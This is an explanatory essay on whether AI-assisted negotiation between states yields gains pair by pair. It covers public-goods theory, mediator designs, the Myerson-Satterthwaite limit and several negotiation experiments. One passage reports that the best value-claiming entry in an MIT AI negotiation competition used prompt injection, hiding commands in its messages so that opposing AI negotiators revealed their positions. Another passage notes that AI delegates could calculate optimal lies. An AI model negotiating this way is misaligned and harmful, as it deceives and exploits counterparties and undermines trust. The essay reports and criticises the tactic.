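# Whether the Benefits of AI-Assisted Negotiation Grow Pair by Pair or Require Universal Adoption

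## What does it mean for negotiation benefits to add up pair by pair?

AI-assisted negotiation is the use of artificial intelligence to help parties reach agreements. An AI system can coach one side, bargain on a party's behalf, or mediate by suggesting terms. States negotiate over trade, rivers, fishing grounds and weapons, and many of their agreements have only two signatories. How much AI could improve relations between states depends partly on whether each pair that uses it might gain something on its own, or whether the benefits might arrive only once nearly every state takes part.

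If the benefits of AI-assisted negotiation required universal adoption, that would be a serious problem for reducing the dangers of AI itself. A single company or government could build a dangerous AI system without anybody's consent. Preventing that seems to require restraint from every actor able to build one, and the number of such actors tends to rise as a given level of capability gets cheaper to reach. So AI tools for cooperation might arrive in time and work well, but still do little because a handful of states didn't adopt them.

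One answer to this puzzle is that negotiation support needs only two willing parties. Two neighbouring states can use it to settle a dispute over a shared river even if no other government uses it, and other pairs can follow later. This answer does not cover everything states might want to negotiate. A compute limit, meaning an agreed ceiling on the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems, may be worth little if a few capable states refuse it. But that difficulty comes from the compute limit, and it does not mean that other uses of the same tools need wide adoption.

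### What two parties can gain

Each side in a negotiation has a fallback, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Neither side has reason to accept a deal worth less to it than its fallback. The joint gain is the total value a deal gives both sides beyond their combined fallbacks.

Suppose an upstream and a downstream state disagree about a dam. Without an agreement, the upstream state gets 10 and the downstream state gets 6, in a unit both accept, such as billions of dollars a year. Their diplomats negotiate a schedule for releasing water that is worth 13 to the upstream state and 8 to the downstream state. The joint gain is 21 minus 16, or 5. With AI support, the same diplomats find a better package, perhaps one that adds electricity sales, worth 14 and 9. The joint gain rises to 7. The difference of 2 is the gain per pair, which is the extra joint gain two states get because AI supported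 their negotiation. If the unaided talks had collapsed, their joint gain would have been zero, and the gain per pair would be the full 7.

Parties can end up at the fallback even when it is terrible. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* begins its account of why states fight by observing that war is inefficient, meaning that for any war, there should be some peaceful outcome that leaves everyone better off. Finding that outcome would bring a very large joint gain, but states sometimes miss it.

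AI can enter a negotiation in three roles. A one-sided assistant advises only one party, for instance by questioning officials about their priorities before they meet the other side. A delegate negotiates in a party's place, within limits the party sets, and brings back a proposal for the party to accept or refuse. A neutral mediator hears from each side in confidence and proposes terms that both might accept. These roles can be combined. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a design in which each party has its own delegate and the delegates talk through a neutral mediator.

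A state can use an assistant without telling anyone, but a mediator needs the consent of both sides. None of the roles requires a third state. However, an assistant that helps one state may add nothing for the pair. If it helps the upstream state push the original water deal from 13 and 8 to 15 and 6, the upstream state gains 2 and the downstream state loses 2. The joint gain is still 5, so the assistant has added nothing to it.

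### Four ways that contributions combine

Economists who study public goods, which people enjoy whether or not they helped pay for them, have terms for how many participants a benefit needs. Each participant contributes an amount *g*, and the shared result is *G*. Economists traditionally assumed that *G* is the sum of the contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) showed how outcomes change when *G* is instead the smallest contribution or the largest.

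A food bank follows the sum rule because every donated tin feeds someone, however many other neighbours give. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* explains that greenhouse gas emissions combine in the same way, since the atmosphere responds to the world's total rather than any one country's share. The problem with shared benefits that follow this rule is free riding, which means enjoying what others provide without contributing, as when a neighbour who gives nothing still benefits from living in a town with a food bank.

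Pushing a stalled van is a threshold case. Two people can't move it, four can, and a fifth makes little difference. In such cases, *G* is zero until the number of contributors (or their combined effort) reaches some minimum, and then jumps to its full value.

The standard example of the weakest link, where *G* equals the smallest *g*, is Hirshleifer's island, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The inhabitants of a low-lying island named Anarchia face a rising sea, and each builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. Once the sea tops the lowest dyke, the whole island floods, so the lowest dyke sets everyone's protection and any extra height on the others is wasted.

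This changes the incentives. Brooks reproduces a small game from a textbook by Hirshleifer and a co-author, in which two players can each pay 1 to contribute. If both contribute, each receives 2 and ends up with 1. A player who contributes alone loses 1, and a player who abstains gets 0 whatever the other does. Free riding earns nothing because abstaining eliminates the benefit. The game has two stable outcomes in which each player makes a definite choice, everyone contributing and no one contributing, so a player mostly needs confidence that the other will contribute. This fits Hirshleifer's more general result that voluntary effort falls short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule.

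Brooks also objects to the island example because an islander can wall in their own plot. If two owners split a square island in half, each has a sea frontage two sides long, and a wall across the middle adds a third. Walling in the whole plot therefore costs 50% more than walling the frontage alone, but the islander who pays for it no longer depends on the neighbour. A problem is a true weakest-link problem only if nobody can protect themselves alone. Smallpox eradication comes closer to this than the island does. The Resources article describes it as needing the active cooperation of every country, down to the isolation of the last endemic case, in Somalia in 1977. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) adds the examples of measures against money laundering and the protection of species whose habitat crosses several borders.

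The last rule is best single effort, where *G* equals the largest *g*. If a family is hunting for lost car keys, one successful searcher is enough and the rest of the searching adds nothing. Resources gives the example of deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do for the whole planet, and expresses confidence that one would. But Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in voluntary effort is worse under this rule than under the sum rule.

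If one dangerous AI system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the world's exposure depends on whichever actor goes furthest, which is the best-single-effort rule applied to a harm. Measured by restraint, the world is only as safe as its least careful actor, so preventing the catastrophe is a weakest-link problem. Nothing about negotiation support itself makes it follow the weakest-link rule. Whether a particular agreement does depends on what the agreement is about.

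### Ten states

If every pair among ten states has something worth negotiating and would gain 2 from AI support, as in the dam example, then *n* participating states form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and gain *n*(*n* − 1) in total. With all ten states, the total is 90. An all-or-nothing benefit worth 90 would provide nothing until all ten took part.

| States taking part | Pairs | Total at 2 per pair | All-or-nothing total |
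|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | 36 | 72 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 90 |

The middle column of totals shows an additive benefit, which is the sum of the participating pairs' gains and needs only one pair to begin. The right-hand column shows a threshold benefit, which is absent or negligible until participation reaches some minimum. In this most extreme form, the minimum is everybody.

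Both columns end at 90, so universal adoption is equally valuable in the two cases, but the loss from a refusal differs. If the tenth state stays out of the pairwise arrangement, the nine pairs it would have formed lose a combined 18, and the other 72 remains. In the all-or-nothing case, a refusal by any one of the ten states eliminates the entire 90. Either state can also walk away from a two-state deal, but only that pair loses its benefit.

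Uncertainty about which states will join widens the gap. If each state joins with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, both states in any given pair join 81% of the time, and the expected pairwise total is about 73. All ten join only about 35% of the time, so the expected all-or-nothing total is about 31. If the probability is 50%, the expected pairwise total falls to 22.5 and the all-or-nothing total to less than 0.1.

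When benefits are additive in this way, each new state adds more than the one before. The second state to join adds 2, while the tenth adds 18 because it has nine possible partners. The earliest adopters therefore gain rather little, and a tool that is costly to set up might not be worth it for the first pair alone. The example also makes the strong assumption that one pair's deal doesn't affect any other pair's gain. Two states can strike a bargain at a third's expense, or use up an opportunity that another pair was counting on.

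### The proposal to build coordination tools early

*AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt (Forethought, March 2025), makes an influential case for such tools. It argues that some AI applications could help people handle the existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) that AI creates. One cluster of these applications would help groups coordinate. It includes automated negotiation, automated verification or enforcement of treaties, and monitoring that can check for dangerous activity without exposing everything else.

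They argued that ordinary negotiation often misses the best deal available to all sides, especially when time is short, there are many parties, or people cannot share information openly. AI could work through far more proposals than diplomats have time for, and could process secrets without passing them on. In a podcast about the proposal, Vaintrob and her interviewer discussed two nuclear-armed states that both want to disarm. A government that seems too willing to give up weapons weakens its position if the talks fail, so both sides posture and may never reach an agreement. A trusted intermediary might learn what each would accept without revealing it.

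The hope was that "labs and nations" would use such tools to find alternatives to racing each other. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conceded that market forces will produce most valuable applications before long, and that deliberate effort might advance some of them by only weeks or months. But when AI is advancing quickly, a few months could decide whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it is meant to counter. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) builds on this point, arguing that if AI changes how people understand events and coordinate before it produces superhuman autonomous agents, the world will be better prepared for those agents.

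Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that speeding up a helpful tool is easier than holding back a harmful one, because technology advances by unilateral action more than by consensus: "If anyone makes the breakthrough, the breakthrough is made." Someone who wants a better negotiation tool can assemble training data, write a benchmark that measures the quality of the deals, or design a usable interface without anyone's permission. But someone who wants to delay a dangerous application may have to persuade everyone capable of building it, because if one developer holds back, another may step in.

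This is a good argument about building a tool, but it applies much less to using one, and the distinction matters a great deal for states. Building follows the best-single-effort rule, so one competent team is enough. Using the tool as a mediator takes two governments, and each has its own reasons to distrust a system made by the other side or by a foreign company.

There has been clear progress in building these tools. A researcher interviewed in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls negotiation by AI agents "now surprisingly feasible" and describes agents that can negotiate, implement and enforce agreements from end to end. But Vaintrob said on the podcast that she was quite worried about the adoption of coordination tools. In its sketches, Forethought expects diplomacy to adopt them more slowly than business, where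 the commercial incentives are plain, and judges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not yet exist. The pilots it suggests are correspondingly modest, such as letting the system negotiate the temperature of an office.

Slow adoption is a different obstacle from needing many users before a tool is useful, though. Forethought's sketches include a tool for "background networking", which would search many people's wishes to find them promising partners. It would have limited value while few people used it, because there would be few partners to find. Two states in a dispute already know who they need to negotiate with. They still have to trust the tool, and their officials have to be willing to act on its proposals, but they don't need many others to adopt it first.

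## How can AI increase what two parties gain from a deal?

Two parties who know each other and both want an agreement still often sign a worse one than they could have reached. Thompson and Hrebec pooled 32 studies in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (1996) and found that in about one agreement in five, the two sides wanted the same outcome on some issue but failed to get it. An AI system can raise the joint gain only by fixing whatever causes such failures, and most research points to both secrecy and a poor search for better terms.

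### Why negotiators miss gains

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) describes a buyer who urgently needs a web address for a product launch. If she mentions her deadline, the seller can hold out for more money, so she keeps quiet. The seller would also like to close quickly, but he says nothing because he doesn't want to look eager. Whoever discloses bears all of the risk but shares the benefits with the other side, so they may well agree on a price and never discuss a closing date that would have suited them both.

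Negotiators also overlook good trades. Suppose the upstream and downstream states from the dam example still have to settle when the dam releases water and who pays for its upkeep. Getting its way on timing is worth 2 to the upstream state and 6 to the downstream state. Getting its way on upkeep is worth 6 to the upstream state and 2 to the downstream state. If they split each issue evenly, each state gets 4, for a total of 8. If the downstream state chooses the timing and pays for the upkeep, each gets 6, for a total of 12. Negotiation researchers call this kind of trade logrolling.

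People miss such trades partly because they assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt them. Yang and Nyarko cite experiments in which negotiators kept making this assumption even as they learned that the two sides' priorities differed. The best package is also hard to work out when there are many issues.

Secrecy makes the trade even harder to find. The two states can find it only by comparing their priorities, but if the upstream state admits that it hardly cares about timing, its neighbour learns that conceding on timing would be almost no sacrifice. The neighbour may then take the concession and keep fighting over the upkeep.

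### How a confidential mediator works

A neutral AI mediator can compare the two sides' priorities without showing either side the other's. It starts by interviewing each party alone, asking what they want, why, and which issues they would give up first. The interview can also help people work out priorities they may not have thought through.

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested this interviewing step by itself. They had 38 students prepare for a dispute between roommates over chores, noise and guests. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes with either an AI system or a professional human mediator. The AI system was better at working out what the students wanted, with a typical error 36% lower than the professionals'. But about 37% of its messages contained affirmation, nearly twice the professionals' rate. Students who talked to the AI rated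 the disputed issues as slightly more important afterward, while those who talked to a human rated them as less important. Frequent affirmation may therefore make people less flexible, which is the opposite of what a mediator is meant to do. In a second study, Bergen and Kraus rewrote the AI's instructions and reduced the share of messages with affirmation to about 17%. The students never went on to negotiate, so it is unknown whether the AI's more accurate picture of what they wanted would have led to better deals.

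Once the mediator has both sides' priorities, it searches for packages that both would prefer. Two issues with three options each give only nine packages, which a diplomat could list by hand, but ten issues with five options each give almost ten million. An AI system can also suggest terms that neither side had thought to discuss, such as the electricity sales in the dam example. The search is based only on the two parties' interests, so a package that harms outsiders, such as price-fixing, can look as good as any other.

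The mediator then writes a proposal. Even if the interviews were discreet, the proposal can leak information, because each side can ask why the mediator thought the other would agree. If the proposal has the downstream state pay for all the upkeep, the upstream state can guess that its neighbour cared less about the money than it had suggested. A careful mediator would favour terms that have several possible explanations, but it can't hide everything and still make a useful proposal.

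Finally, each party accepts or refuses in private, and the proposal takes effect only if both accept. Either party can therefore veto a package that it thinks would leave it worse off. A party that refuses doesn't have to learn whether the other accepted, so if the proposal fails, the party that accepted need not have revealed how far it was willing to go.

In design sketches that Forethought published in April 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Oly Sourbut, Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar explain what each side's delegate would add to this procedure. A delegate learns what its side wants by reading its documents and asking about whatever is unclear. It checks with its principals if something important comes up that it can't judge for them. Along with its proposal, it brings back an explanation of why it would be hard to get more. A trusted third party could run the mediator, or for higher stakes,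 the parties could inspect its code and use cryptography to keep their information secret.

### Improving a deal after both sides have agreed to it

The mediator can also wait until the parties have reached a deal on their own. Howard Raiffa, a negotiation scholar at Harvard Business School, proposed this in 1985 and called it a post-settlement settlement. Weiss explains in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* that the parties pause before carrying out their agreement and ask whether they could improve it for both of them. In the version that Yang and Nyarko describe, a neutral outsider hears from each side separately and proposes a replacement. If either side refuses, the original deal stands.

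Once the two states have signed their first deal about the dam, that deal becomes their fallback, so any new proposal has to beat 13 and 8 rather than 10 and 6. Both states would accept a package worth 14 and 9. The downstream state would reject one worth 16 and 7, even though the total is the same, because it would get less than the 8 it already has.

Signing a deal first also gives both sides less reason to keep secrets. The buyer with the product launch had good reason to hide her deadline while the price was open, because the seller could have used it to push the price up. Once the price is fixed, he can't, so she can tell the mediator about the deadline. If this doesn't lead to a better deal, she still has the one she signed. The seller can admit that he would like a quick sale too.

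Yang and Nyarko cite some direct evidence that people behave this way, from an experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020). Suppliers competed in an auction for a project and knew which location the buyer would like best. That location was sometimes also the cheapest for the suppliers. If they revealed this before the auction, competition could drive the price down, but a winner who revealed it afterwards could keep the savings. Bidders recommended the buyer's favourite location 42% of the time before the auction, and winners recommended it 94% of the time afterwards.

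But a second round is still a negotiation. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this and note that in some experiments, negotiators with better fallbacks were no more open, or were even less open. They also cite work by Fey and Ramsay (2010) showing that adding a mediator does not by itself give rational rivals a reason to be honest. The parties also have to divide the new gains from the second deal. If the buyer admits to her deadline, the seller might ask for an extra payment in return for a fast handover. Disclosure is safest when the mediator leaves the price alone and looks for improvements in other terms. People who expect a second round might also hold back concessions in the first so they have something left to trade.

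### The experiment with 344 negotiators

Yang and Nyarko tried the procedure in January 2026 and published the results on 1 December. They recruited 344 American adults to negotiate online in pairs. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought a web address by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. They exchanged text messages and could make binding offers with a price and any other terms they wanted. The control pairs did nothing beyond this negotiation.

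In the other pairs, an AI intermediary running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, took over after the deal. It had read the negotiators' messages and their agreement, but not the private instructions that described each person's situation. It interviewed each person separately for about three minutes, then used both interviews to write a new proposal, which replaced the original deal only if both people accepted it.

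Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of the 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. Only 12 of the 75 original deals had included anything besides a price. The proposals kept the original price in 73 cases and added other terms. Seventy proposals covered the timing or method of payment, and 65 covered how the transfer would work and who would pay its fees. On a seven-point scale, people in the AI group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on average, compared with 4.90 in the control group. The difference of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11) is unlikely to be due to chance.

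Older software did much worse at the same task. Yang and Nyarko cite *Why can't we settle again?* (Gettinger, Filzmoser and Koeszegi, 2016), which studied a web-based negotiation system called Inspire. Of 163 pairs that had reached an inefficient deal, 52 entered the post-settlement stage and 21 improved their deal, about one in eight of the original 163. In an earlier trial by Rangaswamy and Shell (1997), three of fourteen pairs improved theirs.

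The older systems required people to express their preferences as numbers before negotiating, and used those numbers to calculate better packages. But people's preferences shifted during the talks, and Inspire didn't let them update the numbers. To get an improvement, a pair also had to reopen the negotiation, which participants in the earlier trial found unpleasant. A short chat followed by a yes or no requires much less effort from people, and a language model can use whatever they type.

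Comparing 87% with 13% exaggerates the progress, though. The new experiment put every pair through the second stage, while most Inspire pairs never entered it. Of the 52 pairs that did, 40% improved their deal. The older studies also checked whether a new deal scored higher on people's stated preferences, while Yang and Nyarko counted how often people said yes.

A bigger problem is that the control pairs had no second stage. Participants' higher satisfaction might come from the AI's suggestions, but it might also come from being asked about their wishes, or from receiving an offer that the instructions had described as a "win-win" improvement. Yang and Nyarko mention these possibilities. A human mediator might have done just as well, and so might a printed checklist, since many of the added terms would appear in any sensible contract for selling a web address. The experiment is decent evidence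 that the whole procedure works, but it doesn't isolate the AI's contribution. A third group that received a standard list of extra terms would help.

The payments also made it easier to be open. Everyone received $3 and could earn up to $3 more, depending on how good the final agreement was for them. Participants were told that they weren't competing with their partner for this bonus and that both could earn it. Sellers still did better at a high price and buyers at a low one, but nobody gained simply because their partner lost, whereas rival states often care about each other's losses in themselves.

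People in the AI group don't seem to have saved up their concessions, even though the instructions warned them in advance that an AI would look for improvements later. Of their original deals, 16% contained terms besides the price, compared with about 10% of the control group's.

The size of the benefit remains unknown. Acceptance by both sides suggests that neither thought the new deal was worse, but people also accept trivial changes. Yang and Nyarko didn't assign point values to the terms, so the gain per pair can't be calculated from their data.

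### AI mediators in an angry dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (September 2026), Hale and Gratch measured joint gains, and they included disputes with human mediators and with no mediator. The dispute in their experiment was over a basketball jersey. A customer believes that a shop sent the wrong one and wants a refund, while the seller says that the customer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews, and who, if anyone, apologises.

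The 164 participants all played the seller. Each first divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they cared about each. These points determined how much a settlement was worth to them, and walking away was worth nothing to either side. Hale and Gratch then assigned 55 disputes to an AI mediator built on GPT-5 and 50 to a human mediator, and left 59 without a mediator.

When the two sides' priorities differ a lot, there is more room for trades. Hale and Gratch tested whether AI mediators made better use of this room than human mediators did. They estimated that for each standard deviation of extra room, the AI's advantage in joint gains grew by 0.37 standard deviations. If the two kinds of mediator were really equal in this respect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 5.6% of such experiments (p = 0.056). Researchers usually ask for less than 5%, so the result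 is suggestive at best. The comparison also leaves out disputes with no mediator, so it can't establish that the AI raised joint gains above what people would have managed by themselves, which is what the gain per pair measures.

The AI mediators didn't clearly prevent breakdowns either. Sellers or buyers walked away from 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human mediator. Differences of this size could easily come from chance (p = 0.53).

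The evidence is clearer that the AI behaved differently from the human mediators. Mediators could step in after every message, and the AI suggested a trade 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the humans. In one case, the AI suggested that the buyer either return the jersey, pay for the shipping and get a full refund, or keep it and get a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews. A typical human mediator told the two sides that both would have to compromise. When another AI model rated the emotions in sellers' messages, it found that they became less negative after the AI stepped in, but there was no significant change after a human did.

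The buyer in every dispute was also an AI, GPT-4o, which always had the same priorities and put 57 of its 100 points on the refund. Hale and Gratch did this to produce enough angry disputes, but it left only one party in each dispute with real feelings to calm. An AI buyer may also respond to an AI mediator's suggestions more readily than an angry customer would. The human mediators were crowd workers following a short set of instructions, so the experiment doesn't compare AI with trained professionals.

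Hale and Gratch showed both kinds of mediator how each side had divided its points, information that a mediator would normally have to coax out of people. Their experiment tests whether AI is good at finding trades once it knows what both sides want, but not whether rivals would confide in an AI, so the result is limited evidence about secretive negotiators.

### What happens when delegates do the bargaining

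Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied the other way of using AI, in which delegates negotiate directly with each other. They ran a competition at MIT that drew 253 entrants from more than 50 countries. Each entrant wrote instructions for an AI negotiator, which then played against all the others, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Some concerned only the price of a chair, while others, between a landlord and a tenant or a recruiter and a job candidate, covered several issues that the two sides could trade against each other.

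In the negotiations with several issues, instructions that emphasised warmth led to more joint gain, mostly because warm negotiators reached a deal more often. Among the negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth made no significant difference to the total value, and warm negotiators got less of it for themselves. Dominant negotiators got more for themselves when they reached a deal, but their deals created less value overall. So a state that tells its delegate to be tough may get a larger share of a smaller total.

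A friendly delegate therefore helps mainly by keeping talks from collapsing, which can be worth more than improving a deal's terms, as in the dam example. The entry with the best all-round results reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value. Its instructions made it prepare at length before talking by working out its own priorities, its limits and the other side's likely aims.

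The entry that was best at claiming value for itself used prompt injection. It put commands in its messages that made opposing AI systems reveal their bargaining positions, then used that information to press for better terms. It ranked in the bottom 4% for how satisfied other negotiators were with the experience. Human diplomats can also give too much away, but not usually because the other side hid instructions in a message. This vulnerability is a serious problem for anyone who wants to trust an AI delegate with secrets.

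The competition compared AI negotiators only with one another, and all of them ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. No people bargained over the same cases without AI, so the results can help someone choose how to instruct an AI negotiator, but they don't show whether a pair would gain by using AI negotiators.

### The limit on what any mediator can do

Better models should search for trades more effectively and fall for fewer tricks. But *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that when each party knows things about its own interests that the other doesn't, some worthwhile deals will generally fail, however intelligent the mediator is.

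Their theorem concerns a seller who owns a single object and a buyer who might want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but has only a rough idea of what it is worth to the other. Suppose that each value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and that neither value tells you anything about the other. A trade is worthwhile if the buyer's value is higher, and the joint gain is then the gap between the two values. If every worthwhile trade happened and no others did, the expected joint gain would be

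∫₀¹ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 1/6,

where *x* is the gap and 1 − *x* is how likely a gap of that size is.

To get every worthwhile trade, the mediator needs honest answers. But a buyer may get a lower price by understating what the object is worth to them, and a seller can gain by overstating it. One way to prevent this is to have the buyer pay the seller's stated value and the seller receive the buyer's. Neither can then gain by lying, because their own answer never affects their price. But if the object is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.7, so somebody has to supply the missing 0.4. On average, this subsidy is 1/6, which is as much as the trades themselves are worth. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary arrangement can achieve every worthwhile trade with a smaller subsidy.

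Without a subsidy, the best possible arrangement makes the trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The expected joint gain is then

∫ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

or about 84% of 1/6. Around 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the least to gain.

This arrangement doesn't need AI. Both parties can write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. Each party adjusts its price in its own favour. A seller who values the object at 0.3 would ask for 0.45, and a buyer who values it at 0.5 would offer about 0.42, so they would miss a trade worth 0.2. But in this example, no other set of rules gives a higher expected joint gain.

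The theorem also applies when the parties use a confidential mediator. In their proof, Myerson and Satterthwaite have both parties report their values privately to a broker, who then decides the outcome. They show that this set-up can reproduce the result of any other bargaining procedure. Even if the other side never sees a party's report, that party is still tempted to mislead the mediator, who will use the report to set the terms.

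They also worked out that a broker who wants the most profit allows the trade only if the gap is at least 1/2. The total gain then falls to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of that.

| Arrangement | Smallest gap that leads to a trade | Expected joint gain, including any broker's profit | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade (needs a subsidy) | Above 0 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary arrangement without a subsidy | 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
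| Broker who maximises profit | 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

So it matters who runs the mediator and how they earn their money. In this example, the buyer and seller together keep a quarter of the possible gains if they can trade only through a broker who charges as much as possible.

The 84% figure would change under different assumptions. The theorem also doesn't apply if both sides already know that a trade is worthwhile. If both sides know the object is worth less than 0.4 to the seller and more than 0.6 to the buyer, they can agree on a price of 0.5 without revealing anything. Two states are in a similar position if both know that they would each prefer a particular border to a war.

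The theorem also assumes that both parties calculate perfectly, so the losses it describes come entirely from secrecy. It doesn't limit how much value AI can recover when negotiators fail to notice a good trade. People bargaining without help probably lose value in both ways, so an AI mediator could help them a great deal and still fall short of full efficiency.

### Possible ways around the limit

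The 2026 design sketches accept that parties will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator. The authors hope for a system in which this is rarely a good idea, doesn't help much, or is hard to do at the right moment. In a discussion of the sketches, they named Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem as the main example of the problem and offered several replies, but acknowledged that they had no theorem to support those replies.

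One reply is that real people aren't perfectly rational. If the best lie depends on details that nobody can work out, people may decide it's easier to be honest. This seems plausible for a person in a three-minute interview about a web address, but less so if that person has an AI delegate. A capable AI could work out the best lie, so this protection against lying could weaken as delegates improve. The entrant who won the prize for claiming value at MIT had already found one way to exploit the other side.

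The paper also suggests that reputation and repeated dealings can make lying harder. Over a series of separate deals, a state that describes every concession as extremely painful will stop being believable after the tenth one. A mediator that keeps records could notice the pattern, and other states might hear about it. More rounds of haggling over the same object don't help, because the theorem covers every bargaining procedure, however long.

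However, repeated dealings also give states a reason to keep secrets. The buyer in the web address example could safely reveal her deadline because she would probably never deal with the seller again. Two neighbouring states will negotiate again next year. If one reveals that it would have accepted less water, even after this year's deal is signed, the other can use that in the next negotiation. The mediator therefore has to keep each state's secrets for years, and its proposals mustn't reveal too much either.

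Adding issues to the negotiation is a better reply. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers a single indivisible object, and few agreements between states are like that. According to the textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, the theorem can fail when the parties can trade any quantity rather than all or nothing. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) gives patent portfolios, labour contracts and international agreements as examples of negotiations that cover several things at once. With several issues, a mediator can ask each side to rank them, and a state that exaggerates how much it cares about timing then has to play down how much it cares about upkeep. That makes the logrolling trade easier to find. Ranking reduces the problem of exaggeration but doesn't remove it, because a state can still exaggerate how much it needs from the agreement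 as a whole.

The last suggestion was to bring in more parties. In *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, Satterthwaite and Williams (2002) studied how quickly the losses from strategic behaviour shrink as a market grows. They found that a simple auction with a single price does as well as any plausible alternative when each is judged by its worst case. With many buyers and sellers, one trader's bluff hardly affects the price and mostly risks losing a good trade. In this respect, wider participation would improve each deal, but only if the traders can replace one another. States that buy and sell gas might benefit, but the downstream state in the dam example would not, because it has only one upstream neighbour.

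## What changes when the two parties are states?

A foreign ministry can start using AI without anyone's permission, and some already have. Its negotiators may get better terms, but as in the dam example, the gain might come out of the other side's share. Only an increase in the two sides' combined benefit counts as a gain from coordination, so it matters whether an experiment measured that total or one side's share.

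### Can one state gain alone?

In *When AI Joins the Table*, Rana (2025) studied one-sided and two-sided AI help among 120 senior executives on negotiation courses, who played law firms bargaining over the sale of specialised law books. Both sides, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither side could use a language model, and each of these four conditions ran 15 times. After two and a half hours of training, the executives had an hour to prepare and 35 minutes to negotiate. Those with AI could consult it while preparing and during one three-minute break, but not while bargaining.

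When only the buyer had AI, buyers did 48.2% better than their counterparts, and when only the seller had it, sellers did 40.6% better. When both sides had it, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than in negotiations without AI, and their individual gains differed by 2.2%.

The one-sided figures compare the two sides with each other, so they don't show whether the total grew. Suppose a buyer and a seller would each gain 50 without AI, and AI leaves the buyer with 48.2% more than the seller. The split could be about 60 to 40, which keeps the total at 100 and takes 10 from the seller. It could also be about 74 to 50, which raises the total by 24% and leaves the seller no worse off. Rana's summary gives no joint total for these negotiations, so they are evidence only that the side with AI gets a larger share.

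| Who has AI | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Buyer only, if the total stays the same | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Buyer only, if the seller loses nothing | 74 | 50 | 124 |
| Both | 92 | 92 | 184 |

If states followed the same pattern, an early adopter would want its rival to adopt an assistant too, since 92 is better than either 60 or 74. Each state could choose its own assistant, so the pair would gain without having to share anything, use a mediator or trust foreign software.

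One experiment is weak evidence for that, though. The 84.4% figure comes from comparing 15 negotiations with 15 others, and Rana's summary gives no margin of error. His accounts of how the gains arose also conflict. In the summary, information sharing rose by 28.7% when both sides used AI. In a podcast episode, *AI meets Negotiation Expertise*, Rana says that the gains came despite less information sharing, then reads out an AI-written summary of the paper that repeats the 28.7% increase. The difference matters a great deal for rival states, because they are unlikely to share much information. Rana also promotes his own company, NegoAI, in the episode, so an increase as large as 84.4% needs to be replicated by someone with no commercial interest in the result.

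### Advice that negotiators don't follow

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, so the results don't transfer directly to pairs. Each chip colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on the player's draft move. A delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't veto it. Players could also play any turn without the AI.

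In an earlier study of the same game, groups without AI had achieved 54% of the largest possible joint gain. Access to a delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.033), or 10% after correcting for testing three kinds of help. The advisor and the coach had no detectable effect. Even so, 44% of players said they would choose the advisor for another game, while only 19% said they would choose the delegate.

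Zhu and colleagues blame what they call a human filter. When players asked the advisor for a proposal, they changed it 29% of the time, usually towards a smaller trade. Players who consulted the coach about whether to accept an offer kept their original decision 96% of the time.

This explanation fits the data only partly. About as many AI-assisted trades went through with the advisor as with the delegate, and they were about as valuable. Most of the difference came from trades that players proposed without help, which created 3.1 points of joint gain on average in the delegate games and 2.7 in the advisor games. Good offers from delegates may have prompted other players to make better offers of their own. But players could choose when to use AI, and the more skilled ones may have preferred to play for themselves rather than use a delegate they couldn't overrule.

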